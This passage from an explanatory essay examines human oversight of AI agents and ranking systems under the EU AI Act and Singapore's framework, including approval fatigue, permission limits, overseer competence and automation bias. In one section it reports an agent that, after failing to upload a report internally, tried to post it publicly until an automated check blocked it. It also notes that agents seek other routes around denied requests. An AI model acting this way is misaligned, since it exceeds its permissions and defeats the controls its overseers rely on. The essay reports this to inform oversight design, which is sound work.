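This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning people stop examining what they approve because they have already approved so much. But fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers missed the command near the start. Perhaps they never saw it as their job to read the prompts. They were also in a test environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm, and developers may take more care with their own code. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated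 check, so it had an interest in human reviewers appearing unreliable.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study from the same month, found people more alert, though still unreliable as a safeguard. Participants who worked with ordinary permission prompts approved 40 per cent (96 of 238) of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. The tasks differed too much from those in Anthropic's test for a direct comparison.

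Even an attentive user could not properly assess some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, in many cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

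*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals of an agent's actions may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. Software that treats these approvals as a preference could therefore give the agent permissions that the user never meant to grant.

### Approving only listed actions

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. In its model, the second system can be less safe, because the reviewer tires and approves everything. The result was not tested on human reviewers, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If a reviewer who is asked about every command catches 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, and a reviewer who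 is asked about only a few catches 17 per cent of the dangerous ones they see, the second reviewer catches more overall as long as they see at least 30 per cent of all dangerous commands. Both reviewers would still miss most of the dangerous commands they see.

Large agent platforms already use such lists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's service for building agents, which has two kinds of checkpoint. At the first, a person confirms or refuses the proposed action. At the second, the agent hands control back so that the person can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. The second kind suits the recruiting case better, since a recruiter who dislikes one sentence in an interview invitation wants to correct that sentence rather than block the invitation.

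The list misses any harmful action that nobody thought to put on it, so it matters who writes it. In the randomised study, some participants wrote their own permission rules in advance. In the first batch of submissions, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than ordinary prompts did, though the size of the difference is uncertain because only 16 people in that batch were in the group that wrote rules. Claude Code's users show a similar tendency to permit too much. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half the active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

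People seem to look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste, not safety. But a plan to "contact all referees today" would at least give the recruiter a chance to ask which referees, before the agent writes to a candidate's current boss. Plan approval can't catch an agent that later departs from the plan.

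### Limits on permissions and spending

A limit on what an agent can do works even when nobody is watching. If the recruiting agent buys one advertisement per second at 20 euros each, it spends 6,000 euros in the five minutes before the manager stops it. A daily cap of 500 euros ends the spending after 25 advertisements, however long she takes. Likewise, an agent whose account has no right to delete files can't delete any, however it interprets its instructions.

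Programmers often confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer from which it can't affect anything else. The drawback is mostly inconvenience. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A recruiting agent in a sealed sandbox, for example, couldn't write to applicants.

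*Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed the scope of its task. When someone denies a request, the agent will look for another way, because its designers built it to do so. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Anyone who blocks one route has to consider the other routes that the remaining permissions leave open.

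### Watching the agent and checking afterwards

Many experienced users stop approving actions one by one and watch the agent instead. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but use a different method.

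That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users catch harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also concedes that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can test it before releasing it, whereas a recruiter has no such test for a rejection.

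Live monitoring requires a person to watch for as long as the agent runs. Most of Claude Code's turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. If the user looks away for ten minutes, those ten minutes add to the time it takes to notice a problem.

Review afterwards takes less effort and suits work that can still be undone, such as a draft program that a colleague reads before release. The recruiting agent could prepare rejections overnight for someone to review in the morning. If it has already sent them, the company can mainly use the review to identify which applicants it owes an apology.

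### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. Its list of what overseers must be able to do assumes that they can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt the system and reverse its actions. The first assumption is doubtful when agents work at superhuman speed, pass tasks to other agents and reason in ways that people understand poorly.

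Gardhouse and colleagues examine two standard tools for intervening in AI agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, but after an irreversible action there may be no such state to return to.

An automatic kill switch only works for problems that someone predicted. A manager can press a stop button when she sees something odd, even if she didn't predict it, but the agent keeps working until she sees it. Whether a rollback can undo what an agent did depends on the task. A company can restore an altered personnel file from a backup, but it can't undo an email that a referee has already read.

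They find further gaps around Article 14. The Act requires providers to specify oversight measures, but in their reading it doesn't clearly require deployers to carry them out, beyond assigning competent people and monitoring the system according to its instructions. A provider that builds its agent on another company's model may also lack information about that model that the agent's overseers would need. And many agents fall outside Article 14 because the duty applies only to high-risk uses. It would cover the recruiting agent, but usually not a coding agent that can delete a company's database.

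Anthropic had taken a different position in February 2026, though not in reply to this article. It argued that a duty to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should focus on whether people are able to monitor and intervene effectively. Article 14 is compatible with this position because it doesn't require advance approval for most systems. But Anthropic's argument doesn't answer Gardhouse and colleagues, who doubt that people can monitor a fast agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells agents and mandatory prompts make them less attractive.

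A better answer may be that Article 14 sets a condition for selling a high-risk system and makes no assumption about what agents are like. If nobody can follow or halt the recruiting agent in time, its provider has to slow it down, remove some of its permissions or hold back its emails until someone can. Gardhouse and colleagues rightly note that such measures cost money and undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth buying. That seems acceptable for software that decides who gets an interview. This reading works only if regulators are willing to declare a popular product non-compliant.

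### Singapore's framework

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI) at Davos on 22 January, describes the guidance as advice to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

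IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It describes four levels of human involvement. At the closest level, a person approves every step. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or failures. At the fourth, the person only observes and may audit the agent's actions later.

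Organisations should set checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own, such as for purchases above a certain amount. In the May version, IMDA also tells organisations to prefer limits that the agent can't get around, such as blocking access to a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it. As a rule of thumb, an agent should have no more permissions than the person who authorises it.

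In one of the framework's case studies, the Singaporean bank OCBC uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth comes from. The agents extract figures, write and check, but they can't start work on their own or decide anything, and people review the results at set points. This cautious use is close to the decision-support tools that oversight rules were originally written for, so it shows little about how the framework would work for an agent with real freedom to act.

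Compared with the EU AI Act, the framework gives more help on when to ask for approval and covers agents in any field, including coding agents, which Article 14 mostly does not cover. It also addresses deployers, the area where Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act weakest. But the framework is guidance, and each organisation decides how much remaining risk to accept. The Act's duties will be legally binding once they apply, although they cover agents in less detail.

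The checkpoints can also bring back the fatigue they are meant to prevent. IMDA lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action, so the recruiting agent would have to ask for approval before sending each of its 370 rejections. The company could let the recruiter approve them in batches, but he would again be confirming a long list in one afternoon.

IMDA recognises that people can become less careful when they repeatedly approve an agent's actions. The January version of its guidance recommends training people to recognise typical failures and auditing whether their oversight still works. The revision adds that organisations should track how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. For high-risk actions, it suggests requiring a written justification before the person approves or rejects the action.

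Override rates are hard to interpret, however, because a low rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The company could put an obviously wrong rejection in the recruiter's queue each week and block it from being sent. The paper also recommends that the person who approves an output not benefit from it. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has a reason to let the agent carry on.

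## What an overseer or user must know and be able to do

A stop button or a three-day hold on rejections only helps if someone can tell when to use it. The manager who halted the ranking system over career gaps had to notice the pattern and judge that it was a fault, not a run of weak applicants. That takes knowledge of both the system and recruitment. An ordinary user needs less. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot about her loan should know that it is a chatbot, what it can tell her, and how to question an answer, but she doesn't have to monitor how it treats other customers.

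### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

In the European Commission's consolidated text, two points of Article 14(4) concern the overseer's understanding. Point (a) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

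For a ranking system this is harder than it sounds. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe how such systems usually work. The software extracts information from each CV and from the job description and converts both into lists of numbers. It then measures how similar the lists are and ranks the applicants by the result. One common measure is cosine similarity:

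similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In the formula, *a* is the applicant's list and *b* is the job's. The top line multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the product of the lists' magnitudes. Suppose each list has only two numbers, for years in sales and years in logistics, and the job calls for 3 and 1. An applicant with 1 and 3 scores 0.6. An applicant with 6 and 2 and a beginner with 0.6 and 0.2 both score 1, the maximum, because the measure compares proportions and ignores amounts. Real systems use much longer lists, and their numbers don't have such clear labels. An overseer who reads 0.6 as a 60 per cent chance that the applicant will do the job well has misinterpreted the score.

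Knowing the stages also helps an overseer find the cause of an error. Extraction remains difficult, according to Punzi and colleagues, because CV layouts vary so much. If a strong applicant is ranked 250th, the manager can check whether the software read the applicant's two-column CV correctly before blaming the scoring. Older systems that count matching keywords may not recognize "led a team of nine" as management experience, but they are easier to audit than newer systems, which capture more of the meaning.

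Many providers now build their ranking software on a language model from another company. Punzi and colleagues warn that the provider may then lack technical information about the model, which may make it hard for the employer to oversee the system. Gardhouse and colleagues found the same problem with agents. The problem is real, but an overseer can learn some of a system's limits without seeing inside it. A provider can run the software on pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap and give the results to the overseer. She would probably learn more from them than from a technical description of the model.

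### What the employer has to provide

Article 14 deals with design, while Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

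The Act lists competence and training separately, and a company could easily provide one without the other. A manager trained on the ranking software may still not know what a good warehouse supervisor's CV looks like, while an experienced recruiter may not know what the software's score measures. The Act doesn't define "support", which presumably includes enough working time and someone with technical knowledge whom the overseer can call.

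The overseer also has to know when a problem is serious enough to report. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. In practice, the overseer is the person most likely to notice such a risk.

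Beyond this, the deployer is free to organise its own resources. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained who the competent person is or how to enforce the rule. She says many companies let senior staff go to pay for AI and now hire them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for how common this is. But the practice is plausible, and such contractors would have the competence that Article 26(2) requires but probably very little of the authority.

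### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Baum and colleagues proposed a more systematic list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). As summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have the means to intervene and reduce a risk (causal power), and know enough to recognise the risk and how to reduce it (epistemic access). She must also be in charge of her own actions, and not, for instance, exhausted or drunk (self-control), and she must want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

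Take the manager again, and suppose that the ranking system is once more putting people with career gaps in the bottom half.

- Without causal power, she sees the pattern on Monday but can't hold back the rejections, because only the software supplier can pause the system and it answers emails within five working days. The rejections go out on Tuesday.
- Without epistemic access, she could stop the system at once. But her screen shows only how many applications it has processed, so she has no reason to.
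- Without self-control, she has both the figures and the power to act on them. She opens the monthly report at nine in the evening, after eleven hours of work, and scrolls past the relevant line.
- Without fitting intentions, she reads the line and understands it. Her bonus depends on how quickly the company fills its posts, so she decides to look into it next quarter.

The applicants get the same rejection in all four cases, but each case needs a different remedy. More training would help only when the overseer lacks epistemic access, so companies that respond to every failure of oversight with another course leave the other three problems unsolved.

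Article 26(2) covers only some of these conditions clearly. It requires authority, which corresponds to causal power, and competence and training, which correspond to epistemic access. The "support" it requires may include reasonable working hours, which protect self-control. It doesn't mention the overseer's motives, so a company could comply while paying its overseer to ignore problems. A regulator might answer that someone with that incentive lacks "necessary support", but that reading is strained. Motivation is also a problem in practice. OpenAI uses contractors to grade its models' answers, and McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several lost the job for letting an AI do the grading. They had the knowledge and the access, but apparently didn't think the work was worth doing by hand.

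Each of the four conditions seems necessary, but "if and only if" also means that together they are sufficient. Whether they are depends on how much knowledge counts as "enough", because an alert, honest and well-informed manager can still miss a rare error. If "enough" means whatever it takes to catch the error, the conditions are sufficient by definition. The list is more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for predicting that an overseer will succeed.

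### The framework from the Dagstuhl seminar

The four conditions describe one person, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisation around that person. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so having somebody near the system isn't enough. An organisation has to designate people and train them. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

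The factors that make oversight work can be divided into three groups. The human factors are the overseer's knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour. The technical factors include the model's reliability, warnings when a measure goes out of bounds, and an interface that shows how uncertain an output is. The organisational factors include time, resources and a clear division of responsibilities. A weakness in one group can cancel a strength in another. For example, a senior doctor with an excellent warning system achieves little if her hospital gives her only ten minutes a week to check it.

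The main example is a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans. In the task layer, the software marks suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a safety officer monitors whether the software's performance changes over time. Both radiologists know medicine, but the one making the diagnosis needs to see the patient's scan, while the senior radiologist needs to see how often the software was wrong last month.

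Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, such as an error in one patient's report. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a compliance officer might use patient reports to insist that the developers retrain the model. In the recruiting company, one manager currently does all of this. Under this framework, she may be the wrong person for some of it, because spotting a misread diploma takes recruiting experience and detecting a slow change in the rankings takes some statistics.

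How much an overseer must be able to do also depends on the aim. If the aim is handover, she takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, so she has to know the current situation and be able to do the task herself. If the aim is error detection, she has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. This also requires her to know when not to intervene, because a mistaken override does harm.

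The framework doesn't specify which of these aims Article 14 requires, or how much harm reduction is enough. It grew out of discussions among researchers and provides a vocabulary and a template for documenting who does what. The psychologist Markus Langer co-authored the list of four conditions, the Dagstuhl framework and the study by Faas and colleagues, so their agreement partly reflects the views of one group of researchers.

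### What overseeing feels like

Faas and colleagues asked people who know a task well to oversee an AI system that does it for them. They held four workshops, each with two two-hour sessions, with experts in psychology and computer science. In the first session, participants received a printed sample solution and student answers that an OpenAI model had graded, 41 for each of two exercises. They had twenty minutes to check the grades. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer.

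That leaves less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many participants still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches. Some used what they had learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly. Others concentrated on borderline cases, where one point could matter to a student, or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

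An overseer who chooses enjoyable tests may be satisfied but miss the ones with errors, which doesn't help the student. The other two approaches avoid this problem, and both depend on knowledge. To look for the AI's typical mistakes, a person has to know what they are, which is what Article 14(4)(a) means in practice.

The participants then said they would need to understand their role and responsibilities, have some insight into how the AI decides, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and with the AI. In the second session they designed paper mock-ups of a better interface. The researchers combined the results with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. This produced twelve design considerations.

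They argue that working conditions affect the quality of oversight. Someone who finds the work monotonous and pointless will eventually stop paying attention, so even a conscientious person's fitting intentions can weaken. That is plausible, and it usefully corrects the habit of treating overseers as if only their reading speed mattered. The evidence for it here is thin, however. It comes from four workshops, where participants said what they wanted after a short session with a printed stack of tests. Paper mock-ups can't show whether a better interface would lead them to catch more wrong grades, or keep them interested after six months.

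### What an ordinary user needs

The 2019 guidelines state that users should have the knowledge and tools to understand, assess and challenge a system. For example, a customer with a loan might ask her bank's chatbot whether she can repay early without a penalty, and the chatbot might answer yes. To understand the answer, she has to know that it is based on the bank's general terms and not on her contract. She can assess the answer if the chatbot shows her the clause it relied on. To challenge it, she needs a way to reach an employee who can look at her contract.

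None of this requires her to know how a language model works. Most of it is up to the bank, which has to show the clause and staff the telephone. If the bank does neither, a course on AI will make her more suspicious of the answer but won't help her check it. The guidelines therefore rightly call for both knowledge and tools. However, they call for only a "satisfactory" understanding and qualify the rest with "where possible", which leaves a bank a lot of discretion.

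EU law uses the term "AI literacy" for what overseers and users must know. Article 3(56) of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies to promote AI literacy, but a 2026 amendment weakened that duty. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* explains. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The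 stated reasons are that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

The change is smaller than some summaries suggest, because the old wording, "to their best extent", was not a guarantee either. But a regulator can now ask only whether the employer did something to help staff learn, and no longer whether they knew enough. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), companies are expected to document training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context of use and the people the system is used on, so one video for the whole company would probably not be enough.

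The weaker wording matters less for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) will still require them to have the necessary competence. An employer therefore can't answer a complaint about an incompetent overseer by pointing to its literacy programme.

The customer is in a worse position. She may count as an "affected person" in the definition, but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate a system on a company's behalf. The article therefore requires the bank to do something for its call-centre employees but not for her. The amendment also gives the Commission and the member states a duty, but only to support companies in meeting theirs.

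She does get the notice, compulsory since August 2026, that she is dealing with an AI system. Article 26(11) also helps people who never interact with a system. It requires deployers of high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment and credit to tell people when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them. From December 2027, our applicant in place 250 should therefore learn that software helped rank her, but she won't learn from the notice alone why she came 250th.

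### Whether competence survives use

A recruiter can judge an AI system's ranking of applicants because he spent years reading applications. Once the system reads them for him, he gets less of that practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating the routine work leaves operators with the difficult cases and takes away the work that used to train them for those cases.

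The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to detect polyps, growths in the bowel, at the end of 2021. Doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared the share of examinations without AI in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after the AI was introduced.

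That share fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors were also experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

It is less certain that AI caused the drop. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own beforehand. If the AI was helping at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short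 time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but lost some of the habit of searching, because on other days a screen marked suspicious spots for them. A missed adenoma is just as serious for the patient either way, but a habit may be quicker to restore than a skill.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on whether people acquire a skill in the first place when AI helps them. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task with a Python library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill someone needs to oversee an AI programmer. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference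 could be due to chance.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it supports a narrower claim. The sample was small, the task was short and the quiz came straight after it, so the experiment can't show what either group would know after a year in the job. Anthropic published the research, and the result runs against its commercial interest.

Participants who handed the whole task to the AI learned little, while those who asked it to explain concepts or questioned it about the code it had written did much better in the quiz. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

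Neither study tested overseers, and recruitment differs from bowel examinations and programming. A cautious employer could still act on the findings by having the recruiter read and rank twenty randomly chosen applications himself before he opens the system's ranking. At two minutes each, this takes only forty minutes per vacancy. It keeps him in practice, and the manager can check the applications that the recruiter and the system ranked differently. A new recruiter should probably do this for longer before relying on the ranking at all, since he has not yet learned to judge applications without it.

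Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, and nothing in it suggests that they need it only when they are appointed. Although the article doesn't mention refresher training or practice, an employer who assigns a capable overseer in 2027 and lets her skills decline until 2030 has arguably stopped complying, even if her training certificate is still on file.

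## Whether human overseers catch the system's errors

An overseer with authority, training and a working stop button can still make a system's results worse by overriding correct outputs. Suppose the recruiter checks each of the ranking system's proposals to invite or reject an applicant. He corrects some wrong proposals but also overrides some right ones. His checking improves the results only if his corrections outweigh the errors he introduces.

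### The arithmetic of checking

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that he wrongly overrides. The errors that remain are the ones he misses plus the ones he adds:

final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Oversight therefore lowers the error rate only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Take 10,000 decisions and a recruiter who corrects 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs.

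| | System errs in 5% of cases | System errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 500 | 200 |
| Errors he corrects | 300 | 120 |
| Errors he adds | 190 | 196 |
| Errors after checking | 390 | 276 |

The same recruiter improves the weaker system's results but worsens the better system's. The break-even error rate is e = f/(f + h), or about 3.2 per cent here. It rises to about 13 per cent for an overseer who corrects only 13.6 per cent of errors, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment.

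The calculation assumes that every decision has a right answer, which is doubtful for job interviews. It also assumes only two possible outcomes, so that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong insulin dose can replace it with another wrong dose. Finally, it treats *h* and *f* as fixed, although people become less vigilant when errors are rare, in which case the recruiter would correct fewer than 120 of the 200 errors in the right-hand column.

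Finally, it counts all errors as equally bad. If the recruiter wrongly reverses a rejection, the company holds a pointless interview, but if he misses a wrong rejection, a good applicant loses her chance. At an error rate of 2 per cent he adds 196 errors and corrects 120, so his checking is still worthwhile if each error he corrects would have done more than about 1.6 times the harm of each one he adds.

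Reviewing 10,000 cases at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. With the weaker system, this review reduces the number of errors by 110, which is about three hours of work for each error avoided. With the better system, the company pays for the same amount of work and ends up with 76 more errors.

Telling the recruiter to override the system more often doesn't help unless he can tell wrong outputs from right ones. If he overrides at random, *h* and *f* are equal, and he improves the results only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

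### Automation bias and the duty to be aware of it

One reason overseers miss errors is automation bias, which the AI Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the ranking system does.

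The EDPS report attributes automation bias partly to trust in a system's apparent expertise, especially when the data are so specialised that the overseer feels unqualified to object. People also tend to stop looking for contradicting information once a computer has offered a solution, especially when they have to decide quickly.

Targets can also discourage reviewers from checking a system's output. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but management rewarded them for volume, and many processed the notices without checking them properly.

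An AI system's errors can mislead even experienced overseers. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. In the formula, automation bias lowers *h* and algorithm aversion raises *f*. A warning against automation bias could therefore backfire if it makes the recruiter distrust correct and incorrect rankings alike.

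Article 14(4)(b) also imposes only a modest duty, since it requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, not that they resist it. A provider could argue that a line of text above the ranking is enough to comply. But awareness of a danger does not always change behavior, since most drivers know that looking at a phone is dangerous and many still do it.

Other measures probably do more to help overseers catch errors. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. In some radiology departments, doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. The twenty applications that the recruiter ranks himself to stay in practice would serve the same purpose.

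Explanations are less dependable. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also in the EDPS report, a system recommended antidepressants for fictional patients. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. An explanation such as "ranked low because of limited sales experience" could similarly reassure a recruiter who would otherwise have opened the applicant's file.

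### Professionals with a fair and an unfair system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested what professionals do with a system that they know may discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back, which stood in for creditworthiness.

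The researchers used the results to train two kinds of recommendation system. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind did not use gender or nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 saw grades from the fair system and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The instructions warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

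The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a bias against women with the generic one. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever system they had. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They overrode the system often, but no more often when it discriminated, roughly like the recruiter who overrides at random.

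However, participants in the experiment had little reason to resist discriminatory advice. In the hiring task, the generic system was more accurate than the fair one (about 91 per cent compared with 85), and pay depended on performance, so fairness could cost them money. Real employers often create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops with thirteen participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

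### Copying a biased recommendation

An experiment at the University of Washington found much closer adherence. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The four qualified applicants were all men and about equally good. Anyone who picked three of them had to favour one group.

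Participants did the first round alone. In the other three rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either imitated the bias the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed its direction.

Without AI, participants favoured white applicants for well-paid jobs about 49 per cent of the time. When the system recommended only white applicants, the figure rose to 90 per cent, and when it recommended only non-white applicants, it fell to 9 per cent. When the system was moderately biased, it favoured white applicants for these jobs in about 74 per cent of its recommendations, and participants favoured them 75 per cent of the time.

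A low opinion of the system only partly protected participants from its influence. For well-paid jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 per cent less likely to favour white applicants when the system recommended only non-white applicants. This suggests that the awareness of over-reliance required by Article 14(4)(b) may not be enough, because these participants already distrusted the output.

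Before screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Companies use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first chose people who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13 per cent more often, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant. The test also makes people aware of their racial associations, which differ from a habit of trusting computers.

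The participants were not recruiters. They had little time, and nobody told them that the system might be biased or asked them to oversee it. In 345 of the original 2,300 rounds they even picked the unqualified applicant, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds. Most importantly, the other applicants were about equally qualified, so participants could use the system's recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse applicant. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals their own reasons to disagree with the system.

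This also means no single choice in the American experiment was an error. The discrimination is visible only across many choices, as with the career gaps in the ranking system.

### A case where oversight helped

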